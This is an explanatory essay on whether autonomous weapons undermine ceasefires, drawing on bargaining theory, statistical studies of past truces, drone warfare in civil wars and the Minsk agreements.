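# Autonomous Weapons and the Credibility of Ceasefire Commitments

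## Ceasefires, the commitment problem and autonomous weapons

A ceasefire, or truce, is a commitment by a party to an armed conflict to stop fighting, temporarily or permanently. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A truce lasts only while each side has reason to think that the other will keep it. Some of those reasons depend on the weapons in use, including whether a commander can call off an attack already under way, how much an attack costs, and whether the victim can tell who launched it. Weapons that are cheap, hard to trace and impossible to recall might therefore make a promise to stop fighting harder to believe.

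### What a ceasefire is

Parties declared more than 2,000 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020, according to *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021), and about a third of ongoing civil conflicts have at least one in any given year. There is no generally accepted definition of a ceasefire. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) uses the word for a range of arrangements, including armistices, standstills and cessations of hostilities. A written ceasefire agreement normally states its purpose, starting time and area, lists what the parties may and may not do, and provides some way to check compliance or at least settle disputes.

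A ceasefire's list of forbidden acts defines what counts as a violation, and it can cover much more than shooting. In Liberia in 1993, the parties also prohibited arms imports, changes to military positions, propaganda that incited hostilities, and the use of mines.

A ceasefire, unlike a peace agreement, does not settle the dispute the parties fought over, although it may help prepare for a settlement or be part of one. In 2000, Ethiopia and Eritrea signed a cessation of hostilities to halt the war while they negotiated, then a definitive ceasefire in December as part of the Algiers Agreement. Because the dispute remains, so does the temptation to return to war, and violence rarely stops on the day a ceasefire is declared. Bara and colleagues report that about 70% of ceasefires contain no provision for monitoring or verification.

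### Why both sides can want peace and still fight

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or power the war would end in. One reason they fail to is the commitment problem, which *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) defines as a situation in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it. No higher authority can hold states to their agreements. The problem can arise even when neither side is malicious and both understand each other's motives perfectly.

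Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

Military technology can put states in the same position when it rewards whoever strikes first. Suppose two sides are dividing a territory worth 1. Each wins a war with probability 0.7 if it attacks and 0.3 if it is attacked, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Each side can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack and will not settle for less, but no division gives both of them that much. If the odds were 0.55 and 0.45, each would settle for 0.45 and there would be room for a deal. In general, no peaceful division is self-enforcing once the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubted that this extreme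 case explains many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. On this view, a smaller advantage still shrinks the set of workable deals, which makes every other disagreement more dangerous.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that several kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A side that is weak today but will be strong tomorrow has to promise its rival future concessions to avoid war. Once it is strong, it will want to break those promises. The rival foresees this and fights while it is still the stronger side. In Powell's simplest case, with patient states and a war that destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, the declining side attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. First-strike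 advantages work the same way, since a side that holds its fire gives the advantage to its opponent.

Fearon and Powell were explaining how wars begin, but a ceasefire poses the same commitment problem if one side can use it to recover faster than the other. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem as the main obstacle to ending any war. It found that Moscow and Kyiv voiced nearly the same fear, that the enemy would use a truce to rearm and attack again. Fortna (2003) argued in *Scraps of Paper* that written terms may ease such fears by changing incentives, reducing uncertainty and managing accidents.

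### When keeping a truce pays

Some promises hold without an outside enforcer because the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models the enforcement of an agreement as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. Each side gains by cheating in any single round, but both can do better over many rounds if each retaliates against cheating and cares enough about future rounds. However, a long future also gives both sides a reason to hold out for better terms before they sign. A much simpler game than Fearon's is enough to show when a truce enforces itself.

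Time runs in periods, say months. A party that violates the truce makes a net gain g at once. With probability q, the other side detects the violation and blames the right party, and the truce ends for good from the next month. Otherwise nothing happens. Once the truce has ended, the party loses the benefits of peace, worth L a month. The party gives next month a weight d relative to this one. At d = 0.9, a loss next month counts 0.9 times as much as the same loss today, a loss the month after counts 0.81 times as much, and so on. The weights on all future months add up to d/(1−d), which here is 9.

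A violator therefore gains g for certain and expects to lose q × d/(1−d) × L. Keeping the truce pays if

g ≤ q × d/(1−d) × L

This inequality is the compliance condition. Testing a single violation is enough because the party faces the same choice every month, so if one violation leaves it no better off, a series of them won't either. The condition must hold for each side, using that side's own numbers. A party's commitment is credible when the other side has grounds to believe that the party meets the condition.

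Suppose, with invented figures, that L = 10 and d = 0.9, so the whole future loss is 90, and that a violation brings a gain of 40. At q = 0.9 the expected loss is 81, and the party keeps the truce. At q = 0.3 the expected loss is 27, and the party breaks it. The tipping point is about q = 0.44. Only the party's chance of getting away with a violation differs between the two cases; its aims and hostility are the same. The terms can also offset one another. A more patient party, with d = 0.95, faces a future loss of 190 and would keep the truce even at q = 0.3, because the expected loss of 57 still exceeds the gain of 40.

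The term q covers two tasks, detecting a violation and attributing it to the right party. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, start from the observation that an attacker's expected penalty is the actual penalty multiplied by the chance of correct attribution. They focus mainly on cyberattacks but note that attribution is also a problem in conventional war. If monitors detect nine violations in ten but correctly identify the culprit in only a third of those, q is 0.3.

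### What the condition leaves out

The inequality's largest omission is that a truce can end without anyone choosing to break it. Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors that a defender can make: missing an attack, blaming the wrong attacker, and perceiving an attack that never happened. The first two lower q. The inequality doesn't account for the third, or for real violations that no party ordered, such as a shot by an undisciplined unit or a strike by a faulty weapon.

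The model can include these events by adding a monthly probability e that one of them destroys the truce even though both sides are complying. Future peace is then worth less because it may not arrive, so d × (1−e) replaces d. With e = 0.1, the weight on next month drops from 0.9 to 0.81, and the future loss drops from 90 to about 43. Even at q = 0.9, the expected loss is now only 38, so a gain of 40 makes cheating tempting. Accidents therefore end some truces directly and also make deliberate cheating more attractive, since the peace it puts at risk was less likely to last anyway.

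The punishment in the game is also unrealistically harsh. Few parties answer one violation with endless war, and the research that Bara and colleagues introduce suggests that a party with an interest in the truce should look for a proportionate response, one that punishes the violation without wrecking the truce. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that sides eager to settle cannot credibly threaten to fight on for long after a surprise attack. Milder punishment makes a truce more likely to survive accidents, but it also deters cheating less. If the violator in the example expected three months of fighting and then a restored truce, the future loss would be 24 instead of 90, and a gain of 40 would tempt even a party certain of being caught.

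The condition applies to shelling, raids and single strikes, but not to a blow that could decide the war. If each side can eliminate the other, the side struck first cannot retaliate, so no amount of future dealing keeps the peace. The condition also assumes only two parties. With several armed groups in the field, Baliga and colleagues find that when one becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts to it from the others, who then attack more as well.

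### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The one given at the outset closely follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021). An autonomous weapon carries a target profile, a set of technical features that its sensors and software can recognise, and applies force when something in its surroundings matches that profile. It can therefore work where jamming has cut all communication. The people who activate it may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

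*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) uses another common set of terms, taken from Human Rights Watch, which places the human "in the loop" (a person selects the target), "on the loop" (the weapon selects the target, but a supervisor can override it) or "out of the loop". The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objected that such labels draw attention to the computer and away from how people and computers divide the work, which can change during a mission. For a ceasefire, it is more useful to ask what a person still decides about a given weapon, and until when.

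An FPV drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera. It is a remotely piloted weapon because the pilot chooses the target and can turn away until just before impact. Some FPV drones add software for the final approach, where jamming or terrain often breaks the link. The pilot still marks the target on a screen, and the software then holds the aim. These drones are partly autonomous because a person chooses the target but may lose the last chance to break off the attack.

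A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target. With many models, an operator watches the video and approves the strike. The Israeli Harpy instead searches for radar emissions and attacks their source. Its crew chooses the area, the time and the type of target, but not the specific radar.

Mines have the longest delay between the human decision and the attack. The American CAPTOR, one of Leys' examples, is a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship. A simple pressure mine is a borderline case of an autonomous weapon, since it reacts to any sufficient weight and hardly selects its targets. Both can still threaten people after a truce begins.

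A weapon's autonomy is separate from whether it can be recalled. A long-range drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not select its own target, but its operators cannot recall it if it carries no radio link. A weapon with a supervisor "on the loop" does select its own targets, but the supervisor can still call it off.

A swarm is a group of weapons that coordinate with one another without a separate human command for each. Fifty FPV drones flown individually at the same time need fifty pilots, each of whom decides whether to strike. In a swarm of fifty, one person gives one order, and the drones share what they detect and divide the targets among themselves. Swarms are appealing partly because a large fleet in constant contact with its operators can overwhelm both the radio links and the people. During a ceasefire, however, a swarm leaves fewer people who could hold back from an attack,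 and one mistaken order or one fault in shared software can send all fifty drones.

### Where the weapons enter the condition

The effect of each property on the compliance condition has so far only been inferred. The absence of recall can raise e, because a weapon released before the truce that nobody can stop afterwards may cause a violation that neither side wants. Full autonomy adds to the risk because, as Leys warns, a side may be unable to predict under what conditions its own weapons would fire the first shot. A higher e reduces the weight on future peace.

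A lower cost raises g, the benefit of a violation minus the cost of carrying it out. If a strike is worth 50 to the attacker and costs 30, g is 20. At q = 0.3 the expected loss is 27, which exceeds g and deters the strike. If the cost falls to 10, g rises to 40 and the same expected loss no longer deters it. However, cheap weapons are also available to the victim, and cheap retaliation could raise L. Autonomous weapons are also not always cheap. Leys thought it might soon be possible to rig an inexpensive drone to dive at anything that moves, but expected the capable systems of major powers to grow more complex.

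Weak attribution can lower q, and the fall from 0.9 to 0.3 in the first example shows how much that can matter. The effect depends on how the victim treats an unexplained strike. If it demands proof before it responds, q falls, whereas blaming its usual enemy every time keeps q high. But the victim will then also end truces over strikes that the enemy never ordered, which raises e.

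## What research has found about why ceasefires last

The compliance condition describes what could make a promise to stop fighting believable, but it doesn't identify which promises have held. To find out, political scientists have recorded the terms of past ceasefires and how long the peace lasted after each one. They disagree about how much agreements matter overall, but agree more about a few particular terms, such as demilitarised zones and inspections. Almost all of their cases come from wars fought before cheap drones.

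### Fortna's 48 ceasefires

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. She published the main results in *Scraps of Paper* and then in a book, *Peace Time* (2004). She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a peace breaks down at a given moment if it has lasted until then. The method can include truces that were still holding when the data ended, whose final length was unknown.

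Some wars leave a more stable peace than others, whatever the two sides sign. Fortna therefore controlled for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how the sides compared in power, among other things. With these factors held constant, peace tended to last longer after stronger agreements.

She explained this by three mechanisms, each of which changes a variable in the compliance condition. Some terms make attacking harder. For example, troops who have pulled back behind a buffer zone must cross it before they can strike, which lowers the gain g. Other terms reduce uncertainty about what the enemy is doing, which raises q, the chance of catching a violator. Others prevent accidents or stop them from escalating, which lowers e, the risk of an accidental collapse.

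Accepting terms that make an attack harder can also reveal a government's intentions. A government that plans to attack next month has good reason to refuse inspections or to keep its forward positions, so its rival can treat acceptance of these limits as some evidence that it does not plan to attack soon.

### Which terms went with lasting peace

In their guidelines for a Russia-Ukraine ceasefire, published by the research organisation RAND, Charap and colleagues review what Fortna's book and later studies found about each type of ceasefire term. The sharpest contrast was in demilitarised zones, where peace almost always lasted if troops were at least 2 km apart but broke down in every case with only a limited or partial zone. Peace held with the wider separation after the 1962 war between China and India and the 1969 "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras. After the second India-Pakistan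 ceasefire, in 1965, opposing troops in some places stood less than 30 yards apart, and fighting resumed. The 2 km figure describes the truces that held, so it is not evidence that 1.5 km would have failed or that 5 km would have worked better.

Withdrawal to the prewar lines was associated with unstable peace. Israel, for example, left Sinai after the 1956 war and later fought Egypt again. But peace lasted in every case where a side gave up ground it had held before the war, as China did in 1962 when it pulled back 20 km beyond the prewar line. Fortna warned that enemies cannot easily use such withdrawals to keep the peace, because agreeing to one often means settling the dispute itself.

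Joint commissions, in which the parties deal with incidents themselves, were associated with durable peace, while continuing third-party mediation was associated with a higher risk of another war. In the wars between Turkey and Cyprus and between Armenia and Azerbaijan, talks continued after the first ceasefires, but fighting soon resumed. Outsiders may keep mediating where the dispute is still dangerous, so this does not prove that mediators do harm. Even when a commission settles nothing, it lets each side see whether the other still attends and cooperates.

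More specific agreements also lasted longer, even after Fortna accounted for terms such as demilitarised zones, which detailed texts are more likely to include. Precise wording leaves less room for honest disagreement. If a text just sets a deadline for withdrawal, one army may think it has to start leaving by that date while the other expects it to be gone by then. A clearly marked line also makes it harder to take territory in pieces too small to justify a war. Violence between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Syria, fell after agreements fixed the line. However, Fortna measured specificity by the length of the text, which is a rough proxy. Governments that can agree on a long document may also have been on better terms already.

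Peace lasted longer after formal agreements than after informal, tacit or unilateral ceasefires. Fortna suggested that a formal commitment brings in international law and makes a violation more embarrassing. Suzanne Werner had earlier found no such effect in a study of pairs of states that had fought each other between 1816 and 1992. But Werner counted any militarised dispute as a break in the peace, not only a new war. Both results could be right if formal agreements prevent wars but not border clashes. This distinction matters for drones because a campaign of small strikes could violate a truce for months without amounting to a war.

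Fortna had too little data to judge inspections, because only about a quarter of the agreements contained confidence-building measures, the category that includes rules for sharing information about military activities. Michaela Mattes provides better evidence in her study of 125 territorial disputes between states in Europe, the Middle East and the Americas from 1919 to 1995. Charap and colleagues report that she found provisions for rivals to inspect each other's forces effective, and that demilitarised zones often went with stable peace in her data, as in Fortna's. Mattes studied territorial disputes rather than ceasefires as such, so her results support Fortna's findings without exactly repeating Fortna's test. Truces monitored by third parties also tend to last longer, although researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the monitoring itself.

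Peace generally lasted longer with peacekeepers present, but a mission lost much of its value if war resumed while it was in place. Outside guarantees may also help, but they are so rare in wars between states that the evidence is limited to a few examples, such as the American promise to Israel in 1975 of "remedial action" if Egypt broke its ceasefire.

### The case against the terms

Strong terms may be of little use if one side thinks it could do better by fighting again. Werner and Yuen (2005) made this argument in *Making and Keeping Peace*, using Fortna's own data. They accepted that monitoring and penalties help parties who want peace but fear being cheated, though they doubted that such measures can hold back a party that no longer wants the peace.

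In the compliance condition, the monthly benefit of peace (L) shrinks, and may fall to zero, if a government expects renewed war to win it much better terms. Even certain detection would then not deter a profitable violation.

Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which one side had consistently won the battles. Both governments could then see roughly what another war would bring, whereas a mixed record lets each believe it would win next time. They also found that "unnatural" ceasefires, produced by third-party pressure, were significantly more likely to fail. Outsiders may stop a war on terms that the two sides would not have reached by fighting or negotiating on their own. When the outsiders' attention fades, as it usually does, one side is left with terms it accepted only under pressure.

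But the kind of pressure seems to matter. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) compares ceasefires reached under outside pressure between 1914 and 2001 with otherwise similar ones reached without it. Ceasefires reached under diplomatic pressure were more likely to break down, and those reached under military pressure lasted longer. Economic pressure made no difference in the long run. Pechenkina argues that all pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the settlement, but severe pressure also means that side would lose more in another war, so it has more reason to seek better terms by negotiating.

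In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) expanded Fortna's data to 188 cases from 1914 to 2001 and found that the overall strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no impact on how long peace lasted. Peace did last longer when the war ended with a foreign power replacing the loser's government. This effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy.

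The larger dataset differs from the smaller one in more than size. It goes back far enough to include both world wars, and Charap and colleagues suggest that the added cases may explain the different result. A war that ends with the victor choosing the loser's government poses a different problem from a truce between two armies that can still fight. Fortna's cases are closer to the second situation, although 48 cases are few to base the conclusion on.

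The two studies also disagree less about individual terms. According to Charap and colleagues, Lo and colleagues found that on-site verification and aerial surveillance had a statistically significant effect on the duration of peace. An overall score can hide such an effect because it combines useful provisions with useless ones. The case for inspections is therefore stronger than the case for stronger agreements as a whole, since inspections have support from both Mattes and the study that casts the most doubt on agreement strength in general.

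### Who signs strong agreements

None of these researchers could assign ceasefire terms at random, as a medical trial assigns treatments, because the parties chose the terms themselves. This creates a selection problem, since governments that already want peace may be the ones willing to sign strong agreements, and peace would then last because of their intentions. Fortna addressed this objection, which in its strongest form holds that agreements are "epiphenomenal", meaning that they reflect the chances of peace without changing them.

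A simple comparison of strong and weak ceasefire agreements could make strong terms look very effective even if they had no effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 truces, half are between willing parties and half between reluctant ones. Whatever the terms, a truce has a 70% chance of lasting if the parties are willing and a 30% chance if they are reluctant. If 40 of the willing pairs but only 10 of the reluctant pairs sign strong agreements, 62% of the strong agreements should last on average, compared with 38% of the weak ones.

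Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose strong terms raise every truce's chance of lasting by 20 percentage points, but negotiators save them for the difficult cases, so 40 reluctant pairs and only 10 willing pairs have them. Then 58% of the strong agreements last, compared with 62% of the weak ones, and the terms appear slightly harmful even though they improved the odds for every pair that adopted them.

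In *Peace Time*, Fortna found that states usually invest more in keeping peace when the situation is most difficult. If so, simple comparisons of strong and weak agreements would tend to understate what agreements achieve. But researchers can measure difficulty more easily than willingness, because the cost of a war and the balance of power are on record and a government's plans are often private. Leaders in two equally hard cases may still differ in how much they want peace, and those who want it more may be the ones who accept inspectors.

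Peacekeeping research has gone furthest in dealing with this problem. If the United Nations sent missions only to easy cases, peacekeepers would look better than they are, and if it sent them only to the worst, they would look useless. Fortna compared wars between and within states from 1947 to 1997, controlling for how hard peace would have been to keep anyway. Charap and colleagues report that peace still lasted longer with peacekeepers in both kinds of war. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Fortna examined where missions go in civil wars and found that the benefit remained after controlling for features that might affect both their deployment and the difficulty of keeping peace.

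These studies make it hard to argue that peacekeeping only appears to work because troops are sent to places where peace is easy to keep. They do not fully rule out that the parties' intentions explain the result, since the parties usually have to accept a mission, and a government preparing to attack may refuse one. The studies also cover wars between large, powerful states less well, because peacekeeping is rarer in those wars and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a UN mission to its own war.

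Charap and colleagues make a useful point against explaining everything by political will. The parties cannot see each other's will, so a demilitarised zone or an inspection can help by showing who is prepared to accept limits. The agreement then works partly through selection, because only some governments will accept the limits that come with signing. A mediator who pushes the same terms on reluctant parties should therefore not expect the same success.

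### Civil wars

Most recent ceasefires have been in civil wars, and research on them long consisted mainly of case studies and practical guidance (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, *Ceasefires in Civil Conflict*, 2022). Better data have made statistical work possible. In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* (2021), Clayton and Sticher divided written civil-war ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 into three classes. The simplest, a cessation of hostilities, is little more than a promise to stop shooting. A preliminary ceasefire adds ways to check compliance. A definitive ceasefire includes commitments to disarm and demobilise, and post-war political arrangements.

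Their survival models estimate how long each class lasts. In the main analysis, a truce ends when deaths in battle between the parties reach 25 or when the parties begin a new ceasefire. The choice of threshold affects which truces count as failures. Sticher (2021), in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, lists every deadly clash between the Colombian government and the FARC rebels from July 2015 to November 2016, as the two sides moved towards peace. Five people died in four incidents, so that period counts as peace under the 25-death threshold but would count as a failure almost from the start if one death were enough to end a truce.

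Under the strictest threshold, which counted a ceasefire as over after a single death, almost 70% of cessations of hostilities had ended within three months, compared with about 50% of preliminary ceasefires and 30% of definitive ones. Sticher's tests of the main model, which cover 190 ceasefires and 147 endings, show the same order. At any given moment, a preliminary ceasefire was about half as likely to end as a cessation of hostilities, and a definitive ceasefire was about 70% less likely to end than a cessation of hostilities. The differences remained when the tests included local or unilateral truces, or excluded those meant to be temporary.

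Some ceasefires end because the parties move on to another ceasefire, not because violence resumes. When Sticher counted only a return to violence as an ending, the number of endings fell from 147 to 73. Preliminary and definitive ceasefires still did better than a bare cessation of hostilities, but the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent advantage of definitive ceasefires therefore arises because successful preliminary ceasefires usually give way to definitive ones.

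Sticher's results also show signs of selection. When Sticher tested monitoring separately, ceasefires without disarmament terms were less likely to end if their text provided for monitoring, but definitive ceasefires with monitoring ended sooner than those without it. Sticher suggests that parties in especially difficult cases may write monitoring into the ceasefire itself, while others leave it to a general committee set up under the peace agreement. Peacekeeping had no significant effect in these models. This does not directly contradict Fortna's finding, because many of these ceasefires were early steps in ongoing wars, while Fortna studied peace after wars had stopped.

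A different dataset, compiled by ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), covers all ceasefires in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2020, including unwritten ones. Clayton, Nygård and Rustad used it to study when ceasefires begin. They compared each pair of opponents with itself over time, so fixed differences between conflicts could not explain the results. Parties were more likely to accept a ceasefire when they lacked international support, when violence was intense and when more civilians were being harmed. Mediation also made a ceasefire more likely, perhaps because it gives leaders political cover for a step that might otherwise look weak.

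Those findings do not directly show how long a truce lasts, but they affect how to interpret a fall in violence. If parties tend to stop when fighting is at its worst, violence would often decline somewhat even without a ceasefire. Simply comparing the month before a truce with the month after would therefore overstate the truce's effect.

Researchers cannot just add these civil-war cases to Fortna's 48. After a war between states, both armies can go home. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for covering only civil wars. The opponents in a civil war usually have to share a state afterwards, and one of them may have to give up its weapons. A truce that leaves the political dispute unresolved can hold between two states for decades, but it rarely ends a civil war.

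The studies also measured different outcomes. Fortna measured the time until another war, while Clayton and Sticher measured the time until 25 deaths or a new ceasefire, so a truce that failed by their standard could still count as lasting by hers. Neither Russia nor Ukraine would be likely to accept disarmament of its army, the term that most defines a lasting civil-war ceasefire. Evidence from civil wars is more useful for understanding truces with armed groups, and evidence from wars between states for truces between governments, but many current wars involve both.

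### Small samples and older weapons

Forty-eight ceasefires is a small sample for testing ten or so provisions, and the provisions tend to occur together. The peace between China and India, for example, counts as evidence both for wide separation of troops and for withdrawal beyond the prewar line. El Salvador and Honduras kept their troops well apart and, from 1980, also had a detailed joint commission to settle their boundary. India and Pakistan in 1965 had a poor buffer zone and returned to their prewar lines, both of which were associated with renewed fighting. Fortna urged caution because statistics cannot reliably separate the effects of terms that the same few governments adopted together.

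A perfect record in a small group also proves less than it seems to. If truces with some feature had a true failure rate of 55%, a group of five would all fail about one time in twenty. The failure of every partial demilitarised zone is good reason to avoid partial zones, but it doesn't prove that they are certain to fail.

The age of the evidence also makes it harder to apply to truces between forces with autonomous weapons. Fortna's data end in 1997, and the data used by Lo and colleagues and by Pechenkina end in 2001. The civil-war data run to 2019 and 2020, late enough to include some conflicts with armed drones, but Sticher's models do not include which weapons the parties had. None of this research compares truces between forces that have remotely piloted, partly autonomous or fully autonomous weapons with truces between forces that do not.

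The 2 km finding is the most vulnerable to this change. A strip of that width kept soldiers from clashing by accident and gave warning of a ground advance, but an FPV drone can cross it in a minute or two without any soldier entering the zone. Charap and colleagues warn that the figure does not reflect recent advances in drones and long-range strike, and that a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider. Their warning concerns weapons already in use, most of them remotely piloted, though it is reasonable to infer that it also applies to fully autonomous weapons with similar range. A narrow zone might still make it harder to seize land by surprise, since drones alone cannot occupy territory.

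Joint commissions and precise wording depend less on distance than on whether officers can find out what their own forces did and give the other side a believable account of it. They can at least question the pilot of a remotely piloted drone. But the person who activated a fully autonomous weapon may not have known what it would attack, so a commission might have to rely on the weapon's records, if any survive.

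## Three views of what autonomous weapons do to ceasefires

Studies of past ceasefires cannot show what autonomous weapons do to them, so analysts argue from related evidence, such as civil wars fought with drones, the failed truces in eastern Ukraine and the false alarms of the Cold War. Pessimists conclude the weapons will weaken ceasefires. Other writers think political aims decide whether a truce lasts, whatever weapons the parties have. Optimists expect machines to help by watching the front line and making attacks harder. Most of these writers did not consider ceasefires and autonomous weapons together, and some of their arguments support more than one conclusion.

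### The case that the weapons weaken ceasefires

The pessimists' field evidence comes mainly from civil wars. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that drones make these wars easier to start, easier for foreign states to join and harder to end. The number of non-state armed groups carrying out drone attacks rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023. The drones in this evidence are mostly remotely piloted and range from converted hobby aircraft to the larger Turkish Bayraktar TB2.

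A group needs both a motive and the means to rebel, and drones supply some of the means. A commercial drone costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs several million. In Myanmar, a single rebel engineer can build drones in a cave with a 3D printer and parts from Chinese commercial models. Schwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to groups that want to revive a dormant conflict, the part of their argument most relevant to ceasefires. The M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no air support in their failed insurgency of 2012–2013. When they took up arms again, Rwandan drone strikes supported them, and they captured Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. Rwanda also gave them other support, so the case doesn't show how much difference the drones made.

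Drones can also prolong a war. With cameras constantly overhead, an army struggles to surprise its enemy, and troops who leave cover to advance become easy targets. Arab Center DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* (2026) emphasises that this helps the weaker side, which may be unable to win but can now avoid losing. In Libya, Turkish drones helped the government in Tripoli stop Khalifa Haftar's advance on the capital, which had begun in 2019. In Sudan, both sides have drones and neither can stop most of the other's. The army has intercepted about 13% of them and the rebel Rapid Support Forces about 2%. Drone strikes there killed more than 1,000 civilians between January and May 2026.

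Neither work applies this argument to how long a truce lasts, but it extends easily. A party that can fight on cheaply for years loses less when a truce collapses, so L, the monthly benefit of peace, is smaller. A government may also see less reason to stop fighting at all. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that cheap drones made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate. And if drones make the two sides more evenly matched, more wars will end with a mixed record of victories, and Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires are more likely to fail after such wars.

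The ability to keep fighting can also produce agreements. In Arab Center DC's account of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iran used its large stock of drones and rockets to withstand American strikes and halt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In June the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding on terms that favoured Iran. But drones do not always favour the weaker side. Azerbaijan used them to destroy about $1 billion of Armenian equipment and win quickly in Nagorno-Karabakh.

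None of this depends on autonomy. The main argument about full autonomy concerns speed, and Altmann and Sauer (2017) make it in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They imagine a political crisis in which two swarms operate close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to any sign of attack within a fraction of a second, because the side that waits may lose its weapons. But the sign could be false, since software might mistake the sun's glint for a rocket flame, or a machine might malfunction and move unexpectedly. One swarm evades or fires, the other responds, and the exchange is under way before any officer has understood it. Nobody can test how the swarms would interact beforehand, because neither side has access to the other's software.

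Altmann and Sauer note that algorithms already interact this way in commerce. In 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of American share prices on 6 May 2010. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when this happens, but as Paul Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018), battlefields have nothing similar to stop a "flash war". No authority has the power to halt both armies. During the Cold War, people had at least a few minutes to check false warnings of nuclear attack, and each time they decided not to respond. Fully autonomous weapons could leave no time for such checks.

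Altmann and Sauer wrote about crises between states at peace and escalation in war, but two armies facing each other across a ceasefire line are in much the same position, so it is reasonable to infer that the danger applies to them too. In the compliance condition, it would raise e, the monthly chance that a truce collapses even though both sides are complying.

The same weapons might also tempt a government to attack deliberately. An attacker with a swarm risks few of its own soldiers, spends little and can strike from many directions at once, which is hard to defend against. Altmann and Sauer argue that these advantages give each side a strong incentive to attack first. They concede that a low price alone does not make a weapon more likely to be used. They also say that the runaway exchange can happen only if both sides have autonomous weapons, so it would not threaten a truce between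 a government that has them and a militia that does not.

Altmann and Sauer considered autonomous weapons "not yet operational" when they wrote. But Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. They disagree mostly because they define the term differently. Altmann and Sauer class the systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles as "automatic", although these can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces therefore have decades of experience with defensive autonomous weapons, but much less with weapons that roam in search of targets.

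A supervisor's power to call off an attack is of little use if the supervisor sees no reason to use it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

Horowitz is more cautious than Altmann and Sauer. His article "When Speed Kills" (2019) focuses on two features of autonomous weapons, which GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises as faster operation and less human control over choices in battle. According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz argued that speed could reward whoever strikes first, but that uncertainty might have the opposite effect. A commander who doubts that the weapons will work, or cannot guess how the enemy has programmed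 its weapons to respond, has a reason to wait. In remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz still saw a potentially "large risk" to stability in a crisis from autonomy in conventional forces, partly because a side fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

### The case that politics decides

People who have studied the ceasefires in eastern Ukraine often focus less on weapons. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 were supposed to stop the fighting between Ukraine and Russian-backed forces in the Donbas, years before either side had cheap attack drones in large numbers. In *Presence without Power*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025) argue that Moscow accepted a ceasefire mainly because it expected to go on undermining Ukraine by other means. Because violations carried no penalty, it could increase the fighting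 whenever it liked. One interviewee said that Russia often did so just before negotiators met. If that is right, much of the violence was deliberate and served as a bargaining tool.

Russia also used violations by the other side. Its representatives repeatedly raised individual incidents, even in calls between heads of state, which kept the talks away from the political dispute. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) recorded huge numbers of violations, but this changed little because no political response followed. Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that any mission depends on the political will of those who set it up.

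The evidence comes from nine interviews with former mission staff and officials, as well as earlier research. It is useful for understanding how a party can exploit a truce it does not want, but less useful for judging whether a new weapon could wreck a truce that both parties want.

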